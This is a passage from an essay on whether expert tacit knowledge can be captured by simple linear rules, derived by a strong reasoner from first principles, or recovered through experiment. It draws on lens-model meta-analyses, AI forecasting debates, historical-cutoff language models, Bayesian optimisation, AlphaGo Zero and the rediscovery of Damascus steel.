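- *Re* is how well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes. The *e* stands for environment.
- *Rs* is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgements. The *s* stands for subject, meaning the person judging. Researchers often call it consistency.
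- *G* is how well the two models' predictions agree, and so how closely the expert's weighting matches the best one.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two models leave over: the part of the outcomes that the first model misses and the part of the judgements that the second misses.

The first half of the equation is the accuracy the expert gets from weighing the cues and adding them up, and the second half is the accuracy from anything else the expert does. A model of the expert applies the expert's weights with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is *G* · *Re*.

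Take an expert with *G* = 0.95 and both *Re* and *Rs* equal to 0.8. If *C* is zero, then

expert: 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.61

model of the expert: 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76

Each unit of *C* adds 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the expert's score, since √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6. The expert needs another 0.152 to match the model, so *C* has to reach 0.152 / 0.36, or about 0.42.

A doctor might rate some patients as more seriously ill than her usual weighting of the symptoms would suggest. If those patients turn out to be sicker than the symptoms predicted, *C* is positive, and the doctor knows something valid that the simple rule misses. If her departures from the rule are only noise, *C* is near zero. *C* can therefore be used to estimate how deep a skill goes, without relying on how deep it feels.

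A given *C* gives the expert a larger lead over the model when the cues are weak. If *Re* in the example fell to 0.5, a *C* of 0.42 would put the expert at 0.60 and the model at 0.48. Estimates of depth therefore have to account for both *C* and *Re*.

Goldberg's clinicians had average values of *G* = 0.68, *Re* = 0.46, *Rs* = 0.77 and *C* = 0.08. To match their models' accuracy, they would have needed a *C* of about 0.13. They knew something that the weighted sum left out, but it improved their accuracy by less than their inconsistency reduced it.

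### Results across many studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks (249 in the published 2008 version) and almost 320,000 judgements. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and their models' was 0.64. *G* averaged 0.81, *Re* 0.79 and *Rs* 0.80, which is close to the worked example, but *C* averaged only 0.05.

That last figure is probably too low an estimate of what experts know. Many of the experiments did not report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth counted the missing values as zero. They thought this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data, but some of the zeros therefore come from the design of the tasks. Most of the studies took place in laboratories, typically with two or three unrelated cues, so deep knowledge could add little.

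*C* averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. With the experts' other averages, the equation gives a break-even point of about 0.23, so on these rough figures experts recovered most of the accuracy they lost through inconsistency. *C* was also higher when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when the experimenter supplied them (0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth suggest that these judges were using information the researchers had not recorded. Some of that information may also have been simple enough to capture by adding a cue or two to the model.

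*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) cites an earlier average *C* of 0.08, calls it "quite small" and leaves *C* out of its analysis. Leaving *C* out is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use a formula, but it is the only term in the equation that could reveal deep knowledge.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback, because people seldom get it in ordinary work. In the remaining 35 studies, models beat judges in 42 of 52 tasks, by an average of 0.07. The advantage was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts included zero. In four weather-forecasting tasks, models and forecasters were equally accurate.

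Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error and similar flaws, using a slightly smaller set of studies. The models' overall advantage rose to 0.23 and was now slightly larger over experts than over novices. Kaufmann and Wittmann call the results on expertise inconsistent and ask for more studies that give experts and novices the same tasks, since only one of the 35 had done so.

It is therefore uncertain how much models outperform experts. But the second position only requires a short rule to do about as well as the expert, and the evidence mostly supports that for judgements of this kind.

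### What a short rule can miss

Someone, usually an expert, has to choose the cues before a model can combine them. Dawes accepted this. He thought that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information, and he summed up the method as knowing "what variables to look at" and then how to add. His random weights depended on the same knowledge, since he had to know whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction.

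In one study he describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients who later died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. They recorded several features of each sample, then rated how severe the disease was. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did predict survival. A model that copied the doctors' ratings would not have helped, since in Kaufmann and Wittmann's data such models did no better than the doctors themselves. The doctors' useful expertise was in seeing the features, and the formula still needed a trained person to do that.

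So a simple formula for combining cues does not show that the whole skill is simple, because seeing the cues may be the hard part, as it was for Biederman before Carlson circled the right area. There, a single instruction sheet was enough to teach other people to see most of it, but the Hodgkin's study did not test whether a sheet could teach people to see the cues in tissue samples.

Another objection is that a formula leaves out rare facts that settle a case. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began the comparison of clinicians with formulas in 1954, gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, although he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Such cases barely affect a correlation over hundreds of people, so a low *C* cannot show that an expert never knows better. They may still matter a great deal, as the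 hatchery's fines for mistakes did.

Dawes replied that people remember the times they were right to overrule a formula and forget the times they were wrong. A hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula because it made obvious errors, although as far as Dawes and Goldberg knew, no clinician had ever done better. He suggested that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and count the successes and failures. The count would show whether a particular clinician does better by overruling the formula, but only if it included enough rare cases.

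The tasks researchers choose also favour simple rules. To fit a model, researchers need many similar cases, cues they can turn into numbers and an outcome they can check. Most of the judges that Kaufmann and Wittmann studied worked from written profiles and never met the person or saw the object they were judging. Linear models also work best when increasing a cue always moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the other cues are. Test scores behave like that, but the amount of grease on the thread in the sapphire experiments did not, because both too much and too little lowered the result. A weighted sum could represent this only if someone first recoded the cue as the distance from the right amount.

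Proponents can answer that many important decisions do resemble these tasks, including admissions, lending and parts of diagnosis. Dawes pointed out that in 25 years critics had not produced other judges or outcomes that reversed the findings. But these replies support the claim only for prediction from recorded cues, and many skills involve much more than that.

Each of these models gives a number or a label for a case that someone else has already prepared. A person building a TEA laser has to decide what to do next, without a list of scored options, and then do it. A short rule might predict which lasers will work without helping anyone to build one. Short rules could still replace some judgements within a craft, such as when to accept a reading, while the rest would have to be learned through practice. Biederman and Shiffrar thought it very unlikely that their trainees could match the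 professionals if they went straight to a hatchery, because they had learned nothing from the sheet about handling a chick.

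## The view that a strong enough reasoner could work it out from first principles

Some people think a mind that reasons much better than ours could work out what experts know from textbooks alone, with no expert to copy and no workshop to practise in. They think this knowledge follows from laws and facts that are already public, and that people need years of practice only because they reason slowly and waste most of the evidence they see.

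### How much a mind could learn from little evidence

The best-known argument for this view is *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, and each becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes form a message of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. Then the stars stop changing for ten years.

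Researchers work out that the message is a picture, 256 rows by 512 columns, and that it may show objects in a space with five dimensions. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, they show gifted students the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224. A second picture rules out the main rival theory, a third leads to a major correction, and from the fifth onwards the pictures look almost exactly as expected. Eventually the humans get onto the aliens' computer network and persuade someone to mix some vials, which produce molecular machines, by which time three days have passed for the aliens.

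Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, under consideration by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that one bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so *k* bits can at best single out one of 2*ᵏ* equally likely hypotheses. But 30 bits are enough for a billion hypotheses, and the first picture in his story contained over four million bits. He adds that a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, which matters a great deal for practical skills.

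The apple is a weak example. Three frames taken at equal intervals *t* give three heights and therefore one acceleration,

*a* = (*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / *t*².

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a reply by a computational physicist, calls the passage wrong or at least misleading. Just checking that the apple's acceleration stays the same would take a fourth video frame. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's answer by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect.

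Yudkowsky claimed only that a good enough mind would have thought of both Newton's and Einstein's theories, not that the frames would favour Einstein's. That is plausible, since Riemann had invented the geometry before Einstein needed it. But an engineer still has to know which hypothesis is true. The people in the story also get help from the aliens' experiments, which they learn about by reading some of the aliens' physics papers before they build anything.

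### A superintelligence in ancient Rome

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made a more modest claim about technology in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (Patel, 2025), a podcast discussion with the host Dwarkesh Patel and the blogger Scott Alexander. Patel imagined a late Roman emperor who wants an industrial revolution and has worked out that it requires machines. Patel doubted the emperor would know what to do next. He would rather send back modern people who know roughly how history went than a superintelligence that knew only the Roman world.

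Kokotajlo preferred the superintelligence. He thought it could have guessed that machines would one day burn fuel to make steam, and that cars were possible and would matter enormously to the economy. This is hard to test, because anyone judging how guessable the steam engine was already knows about steam engines. The Romans also had part of the idea, since Hero of Alexandria described a ball spun by jets of steam in the first century. But a useful engine needed, among much else, a piston that fitted its cylinder closely.

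Kokotajlo conceded that superintelligences might at first lack the practical know-how. He said that he and Alexander had deliberately avoided writing a scenario in which AIs skip the experiments and jump to the right answers. He expected them to learn by doing, in many laboratories and factories at once, and to need less practice to learn the same amount. So he relies on pure reasoning for the general direction of technology and on practice for the details, where most tacit knowledge is.

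Patel doubted that reasoning could give even the general direction. In his view, Thomas Newcomen and James Watt were tinkering, and nobody worked backwards from an industrial revolution to the engine it would need. He also pointed to SpaceX, which took two decades of experiments, with unexpected failures, to get from a small rocket to a very large one, although people had been building rockets since the 1940s or 1960s. The rocket is the better example, because the basic physics was public throughout. But SpaceX may have run more tests than it needed if testing was cheaper than calculating.

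Kokotajlo replied that if progress came mainly from lucky accidents, the companies running the most experiments would win. He said that small AI startups with a clear vision had repeatedly beaten large companies with more researchers and computing power. This is some evidence that judgement can replace experiments, but the startups' researchers had learned from earlier experiments, so it isn't evidence that judgement can come from first principles.

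Alexander expected AIs to rely more on simulation, suggesting that if people now do half their development by simulation and half by testing, AIs might move to 90% and 10%. None of the three thought testing would disappear, and they disagreed mainly about speed. Patel guessed that an army of superintelligences would need about ten years to build a robot economy that could run without people, while the scenario allowed about one.

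### Practices that work although nobody can say why

Patel also brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that people owe their success mostly to what they inherit from earlier generations. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich describes how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that releases cyanide. They scrape and grate it, wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. They have not traditionally known about cyanide, and follow these steps because their mothers and grandmothers did.

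Henrich argues that a clever individual would probably do worse. Boiling cassava root removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so an intelligent newcomer would reasonably drop the grating and the two-day wait. The remaining cyanide causes harm over years, too slowly for anyone to connect it with the food. The Portuguese took cassava to Africa without the whole procedure, and chronic poisoning from badly prepared cassava still occurs there.

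A chemist can now explain the procedure. Grating breaks the plant's cells, which lets an enzyme react with a compound that contains cyanide and form a gas that can escape. Someone who knew this could probably design a safe procedure without watching a Tukanoan cook. But chemists had to analyse the root to find the compound, and a reasoner without that result would have no particular reason to grate the root.

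Alexander made a similar point about the European explorers who starved in Australia where local people found plenty to eat. He thought it unfair to compare a newcomer with people who had a head start of 50,000 years, and said a team of botanists with modern equipment would work out which plants were safe in far less time. He is surely right, but the botanists would do it by testing plants, so his example supports recovery by experiment more than derivation from first principles.

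In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues looked for Henrich's effect in the laboratory. Participants, arranged in 14 chains of five, tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible by sliding four weights along its spokes. Each had five attempts and could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

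In a second set of chains, people could also write down a theory for their successor, but the wheels improved no faster. Most theories mentioned only one of the two factors that matter, and people who inherited such a theory tried fewer arrangements and learned less about the other factor. This result counts against the expectation that explanation speeds up improvement, though the explanations came from people who had made five attempts and had no training in mechanics.

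In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), François Osiurak and colleagues disputed the experiment's main result. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheel improved. So it is unsettled whether people improve such things without understanding them, or learn something that the original test of understanding missed.

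Either way, the wheel is an easy case for a reasoner. A balanced wheel rolling down a slope of angle *θ* accelerates at

*a* = *g* sin *θ* / (1 + *I* / (*m r*²)),

where *m* is its mass, *r* the radius of the part that touches the track, and *I* its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning. Moving the weights towards the hub reduces *I* and makes the wheel faster. Leaving one weight further out, near the top and slightly forward, gives the wheel a push at the start. A physics student could find a nearly optimal arrangement on paper. The experiment suggests that a group can get there without understanding, but it doesn't show that a group has to.

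### What derivation requires

The wheel is easy because the laws that govern it are known, the calculation is manageable, and the student can see where everything is at the start. Many practical problems lack at least one of these advantages.

Sometimes nobody yet knows the laws needed to derive the answer. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) gives the example of Thomas Edison, who tried 1,600 materials to find a good light-bulb filament. No physicist of the time could have calculated the answer, because the theory of how electrons behave in solids was decades away.

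Sometimes the laws are known but the calculations are too long to carry out. Physicists have had the equations behind ordinary chemistry since the 1920s. But an exact description of *n* interacting particles, each with two possible states, can take 2*ⁿ* numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and have to check them against measurements. Patel argued that if curing cancer depends on simulating a cell, a million superintelligences in the 1960s would first have had to invent and manufacture modern computer chips.

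More intelligence could help with both of those, by finding better theories and better approximations. It is less help when the reasoner does not know what is in front of it. Take a bar of silicon, the material of computer chips. One cubic centimetre contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and at room temperature pure silicon has about 10¹⁰ free electrons in that volume to carry current. Each phosphorus atom that takes the place of a silicon atom adds roughly one more. If the bar contains one phosphorus atom for every billion silicon atoms, then it has

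5 × 10²² × 10⁻⁹ = 5 × 10¹³

extra free electrons per cubic centimetre. That is 5,000 times as many as in pure silicon, and the bar conducts electricity thousands of times better. A label promising 99.9999% purity would still be accurate if there were a thousand times as much phosphorus. If the impurity were boron, there would be fewer free electrons, and the current would flow mainly through the gaps they left.

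A perfect reasoner could calculate how the bar would behave with any of these impurities, but it could not tell which calculation applied to this bar, because nothing it had read would be correlated with the answer. A technician with a meter could find out in a few minutes. The Glasgow physicists who tried to reproduce the Russian sapphire result had a similar problem to the reasoner's when they spent three weeks on a crystal that was worse than its owner had told them.

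When Understanding AI asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom about the trial and error that new technology seems to need, he answered that a smarter designer would choose a design that works whatever the unknown values turn out to be, much as toy bricks click together without anyone measuring them. Chip makers do something like this when they deliberately add 5 × 10¹⁶ phosphorus atoms per cubic centimetre, because the stray 5 × 10¹³ then change the total by only 0.1%. But they can rely on this only because someone has measured how large the stray amount is likely to be. The approach also doesn't help a person who has to work with a material, a patient or a machine that already exists.

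### Mathematical proof

Mathematics meets these requirements better than any craft. A mathematician starts from axioms that are written down in full, and no impure material can spoil the result, so the only doubt is whether anyone can find the argument.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The function is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had produced with the help of its model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

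The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) found that the proof's main theorems depend on only three standard axioms.

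The proof counts as a derivation even though the model ran a checker. The model learns from failed attempts, as it would in an experiment, but the checker only carries out steps that a patient reasoner could carry out alone, and it provides no new information about the world. The proof therefore shows that an AI model can now derive things that generations of experts could not. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had announced a related result that Claude found while trying to prove the hypothesis, and said it had been unable to resolve the hypothesis itself.

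Claude started with more than three axioms. It had learned from what mathematicians have written, it worked with the mathematician Alpöge, and the proof builds on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people had already translated into Lean. All of this except Alpöge's help is public, so using it fits the definition of rederiving. Mathematicians also have an unwritten sense of which approaches are worth trying. Claude must have picked up something like it, got it from Alpöge, or managed without it, and the finished proof does not show which.

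### Models that have not read the answer

Physics is a harder test, because the theorist has to guess laws that nobody has written down. Asking a current model to rediscover Einstein's theory of relativity proves little, since its training data includes his work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a mid-sized language model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted the evidence more deeply. The episodes included Einstein against Lorentz on moving bodies, two rival explanations of quasicrystals, and some invented cases. The model was right 87% of the time when the episodes had their real names and 48% when the names were disguised, where guessing would average 50%. Even with disguised names, it got the Einstein case right every time, perhaps because the equations made the case recognizable. There were only 60 trials in each condition,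 but memory evidently accounted for much of the apparent insight.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a cleaner test: train a model only on text written up to 1911 and see whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups have since built models of this kind. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*, describes one called Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a lift and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and produced plausible-sounding physics of the period.

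Even the good answer depended partly on hindsight. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used reinforcement learning to train a version of the model to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. Physicists in 1900 did not have a list of the anomalies that would turn out to matter, and choosing them was a large part of the discovery.

The biggest of these models in early 2026 was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, propose testing such models on later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's theory of computing machines, but do not report that talkie rederived any of them. They also tested it on Python, a programming language from the 1990s, although it should never have seen a computer program. They showed it a few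 example programs and asked for new ones. Its correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, which took some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

However, some later material had slipped into Talkie's training text, through wrong dates or modern introductions, for example, so the model had information about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, filtered their sources more strictly and measured how improbable their model rated later events, but did not ask it to discover anything.

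They also gave several historical models a multiple-choice test of school science:

| Model | Text up to | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hla's GPT-1900 | 1900 | 23.9% |
| Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small modern model | 2025 | 51.6% |

Guessing would score about 25%. Some questions are unfair to a model whose knowledge ends in 1913, but a system that does little better than chance at school science was unlikely to discover relativity. The failures so far are therefore almost no evidence about what a strong reasoner could do. A fair test would need a historical model as capable as today's best, and there may not be enough old text to train one.

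Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that making models larger would not help. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he accepts that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but argues that it could not come up with them, because Einstein had too little data to generalise from and nobody can deduce a starting assumption. Zahavy calls the missing step a jump, and thinks models would need a realistic simulation of the physical world to make it. The gap between proving and theorising is real, but calling models "structurally incapable" is a strong verdict to base on one historical case. According to Zhang, when an AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan judged that it had introduced some small new abstractions, though it was still combining ideas from the literature.

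Discoveries also vary in how big a jump they need. *Convergences and Divergences* (2025) quotes a 1955 letter in which Einstein wrote that special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, "was ripe for discovery in 1905", and underlined "special". *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) derives the theory by reasoning that was available in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The derivation comes from someone who already knew the result, but it suggests that special relativity could have been derived long before it was.

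*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems artificial universes with hidden laws, which no model can have read about. Zhang reports a similar early experiment, in which Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model built to predict orbits the motions of many simulated planetary systems, all of which obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something from them, but it came up with a different law for each system, and every one was wrong. The true law fits on one line and the data had no hidden impurities, so the failure lay in the model's reasoning. However, nobody had trained the model to look for a single law behind the orbits.

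## The view that it can be recovered by experiment

People who hold the fourth position think experiments can reveal what experts know, much as measuring a bar of silicon reveals things that reading would not. Experts learned most of what they know beyond the textbooks by trying things and seeing what happened. Anyone who can try the same things and measure the results has access to the same information, so they could learn what the expert knows without being told. This works only if there is a regular pattern to learn and the results reveal it, and it is practical only if it takes a manageable number of trials.

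### When practice produces real skill

Two psychologists who expected to disagree worked out when experience makes people skilled. Gary Klein had studied the commanders of firefighting crews and admired their intuition, while Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they agreed that people should trust an expert's intuition only under two conditions:

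- The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, which really do go with the outcome.
- The expert has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through practice with good feedback.

A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander who has seen many fires has had the chance to learn them. A stock trader has no such chance, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it. An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Kahneman and Klein count poker as regular because a skilled player can recognise a good bet, even though some good bets lose.

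Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of their work and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein think most professions show this mix. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

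An experimenter needs the same two conditions. If the environment has no regularities, there is nothing for experts or experimenters to find. Where experts do have real skill, the environment must have been regular and its feedback good enough for somebody to learn from. This is the best general argument for the fourth position, but it doesn't show how much time and effort the experiments would take. Chess masters need an estimated 10,000 hours to acquire their skill and may recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Some skills took longer than one lifetime to develop, as the Tukanoan method of preparing cassava probably did.

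Experimenters have one advantage over most experts, who have to take cases as they come. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. He had plenty of feedback, but all of it was misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments "wicked". If the physician had tossed a coin to decide which of the suspected patients to examine, he would soon have noticed that those he did not examine stayed well.

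### What determines the cost

Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI and how research works, argues that even the best reasoner in the world could not skip experiments when the details are unknown, though it might need fewer of them. He names three factors that determine how fast a learner makes progress:

- Throughput is the number of trials the learner can run.
- Modelling efficiency is how much the learner gets out of each trial.
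- Exploration quality is how well the learner chooses the trials.

Edison relied mainly on throughput in his search for a light-bulb filament. The Glasgow physicists could not do that with their sapphire crystals, since they managed only 20 arrangements in three weeks. People often group the other two factors, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, as "sample efficiency", but a learner can be good at one and bad at the other, and will learn little from a badly chosen experiment even after drawing every possible conclusion from it.

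Sourbut thinks good exploration depends partly on general habits, such as planning and keeping an open mind, and partly on research judgement, which people acquire separately in each field by working in it. This is a problem for the fourth position, because newcomers lack the judgement that would keep the number of trials down. Sourbut expects AI models to have some ways around it. They pick up hints of good judgement from what researchers write, and many copies of a model could share everything they each observe. He also suggests training models on laboratory notes and interviews with researchers, though that would mean learning from the experts again.

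### Choosing the next trial

Statisticians have turned part of this judgement into a procedure called Bayesian optimisation. In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) recommends it when trials are so slow or expensive that the experimenter can run a few hundred at most. A chemist might use it to find the temperature and acidity that give the highest yield from a reaction.

1. She runs a few trials at scattered settings.
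2. A computer fits a statistical model to the results. For every untried setting, the model gives a predicted yield *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is. The uncertainty is small close to settings she has tried and grows further away.
3. A rule turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and she runs the trial with the highest score.
4. She adds the result to the data, the computer updates the model, and she returns to step 3 until her budget runs out.

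The most common rule is expected improvement. If the best yield so far is *f*\*, a new trial that beats it counts for the difference, and one that doesn't counts for nothing. The score is the average over all the results the model considers possible. When those follow a bell curve, it has an exact formula, which *Bayesian Optimisation* (2025) gives in this form:

EI = (*μ* − *f*\*) Φ(*z*) + *σ* φ(*z*), where *z* = (*μ* − *f*\*) / *σ*

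Here Φ(*z*) is the probability of beating the best result so far, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*.

Suppose the chemist's best yield is 60. The model predicts 62 ± 1 for one setting and 58 ± 8 for another, where the figure after ± is the standard deviation. For the first, *z* is 2, and for the second it is −0.25, so the scores are

62 ± 1: (2 × 0.977) + (1 × 0.054) ≈ 2.0

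58 ± 8: (−2 × 0.401) + (8 × 0.387) ≈ 2.3

The chemist should try the second setting, although she expects it to do worse than what she already has. It has a 40% chance of beating 60, compared with 98% for the first setting. But when it does beat 60, it does so by an average of 5.7, compared with 2.1 for the first setting. If another trial nearby left the prediction at 58 but halved the uncertainty to 4, the second setting's score would drop to 0.8 and she should switch to the first.

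None of this requires advice from an experienced chemist, but someone has to choose which variables to test and over what range. Frazier adds that the method works best with fewer than about 20 variables. If the variable that matters is left out, the procedure will optimize only the others.

### The cost of noise

In the chemist's example, a trial at a given setting always gives the same yield. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) traces the expected improvement rule to work from 1998 that made the same assumption, and adapts the rule for results that vary, or are noisy. Noise makes experiments more expensive whichever rule the experimenter uses.

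Take the simplest experiment, a comparison of two conditions with *n* trials in each. Let *σ* now stand for the spread of results within a condition and *d* for the true difference between the conditions. The measured difference between the two averages has a typical error of *σ*√(2/*n*). Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm. For that, *d* has to be about 2.8 times the typical error, which gives

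*n* ≈ 16*σ*² / *d*²

If the effect is half the size of the noise, the experimenter needs 16 × 4 = 64 trials in each condition, or 128 in all. Running them one after another takes about two hours if each trial lasts a minute, and 32 years if each lasts three months.

A laboratory with 128 copies of the equipment could finish the slow version in three months. Halving the noise cuts the number of trials to a quarter. An experimenter can also test several suspected causes at once. Seven yes-or-no choices have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Running each combination once gives, for every choice, 64 trials that include it and 64 that don't, so the same 128 trials can test seven causes instead of one.

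Large effects also take far fewer trials to detect than small ones. If the difference is twice the size of the noise, four trials per condition are enough. A detail that decides whether a technique works at all should therefore take only a few trials to confirm, once somebody thinks of testing it.

### Go without human games

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game go without seeing any human games (Silver and Hassabis, 2017). Earlier versions were first trained on thousands of them. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and an untrained neural network, so at first it played at random.

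It improved by playing against itself. The network suggested moves, and a search program looked ahead from them and chose one. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. The better network made the search stronger, and the stronger search produced better games to learn from.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Silver and Hassabis say that it rediscovered in days what people had taken thousands of years to learn, and then found new moves.

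DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games for comparison. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but played worse. So AlphaGo Zero learned to play better than the masters without recovering everything they knew, which is enough for people who care more about the result than about the masters' methods.

Go suits this approach unusually well. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, every game has a clear winner, and losing does no harm. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, whereas two people would need 114 years to play a million one-hour games without a break. Silver and Hassabis hoped similar methods would help in the search for new materials, but a single trial in that field can take months.

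### Damascus steel

Metallurgists recovered the lost craft of forging Damascus blades from small ingots of Indian steel with far fewer trials. The best blades have swirling pale lines on a nearly black background, formed by bands of tiny iron carbide particles. After about 1850 nobody could make them. Old blades survived, chemists had measured their main ingredients by the 1920s, and English travellers had described how Indian workers made the ingots, but modern smiths still could not reproduce the blades reliably.

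Verhoeven (2016), a metallurgist at Iowa State University, describes how he and Al Pendray, a blacksmith in Florida, found out what was missing. Verhoeven expected from theory that slow cooling would line up the carbide particles, but when he tried it, they were scattered almost at random. He also failed to get the right structure with a recipe published by two Stanford metallurgists, Jeffrey Wadsworth and Oleg Sherby. Pendray, meanwhile, had made hundreds of ingots in a home-made furnace. Several of his blades matched the old ones, but many did not, and he could not tell why.

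The two began working together in the late 1980s. By 1992 they could publish a method for making a good blade, but the results remained erratic. They spent about four years considering possible causes, including the glass and leaves that Indian workers put into the crucible, the crucible walls, the cooling rate, and the phosphorus and sulphur in the steel. They put a temperature sensor inside the crucible so that Pendray could repeat each melt more exactly, which reduced random variation.

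Then Pendray noticed that he always succeeded when he combined a very pure iron with Sorel iron, which is made from a Canadian ore. By the end of 1994, all eight ingots he had made this way had produced the pattern, and all three he had made from the pure iron and graphite had failed. If the choice of iron made no difference, the chance that the three failures among the 11 ingots would be exactly those three would be 1 in 165.

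Chemical analysis showed that the good ingots contained more vanadium, chromium and titanium. In late 1995 Verhoeven and Pendray added these three elements to the pure iron and got the pattern. Neither pure iron alone nor pure iron with phosphorus and sulphur produced it. Only the vanadium level was much higher in the new ingots than in the plain ones, so vanadium was probably responsible. As little as 0.004% is enough, or about a tenth of a gram in an old 2.3-kilogram ingot. Verhoeven admits he had not looked for such traces earlier because he did not believe such small amounts could matter.

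Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch (1998), in *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades*, found at least that much vanadium in six of seven old blades. The seventh contained more manganese, which can have a similar effect. They point out that the old smiths could teach apprentices how to forge the steel but could not have told them about the vanadium, since an ingot that contains it looks like any other. They suggest that the ore eventually ran out or became inaccessible, the technique stopped working, and the smiths died without passing on the rest of the technique. Nobody had the data on Indian ores to test this explanation. But if the smiths did not know about the vanadium, interviewing them could not have revealed it, as with the short lead in the TEA laser.

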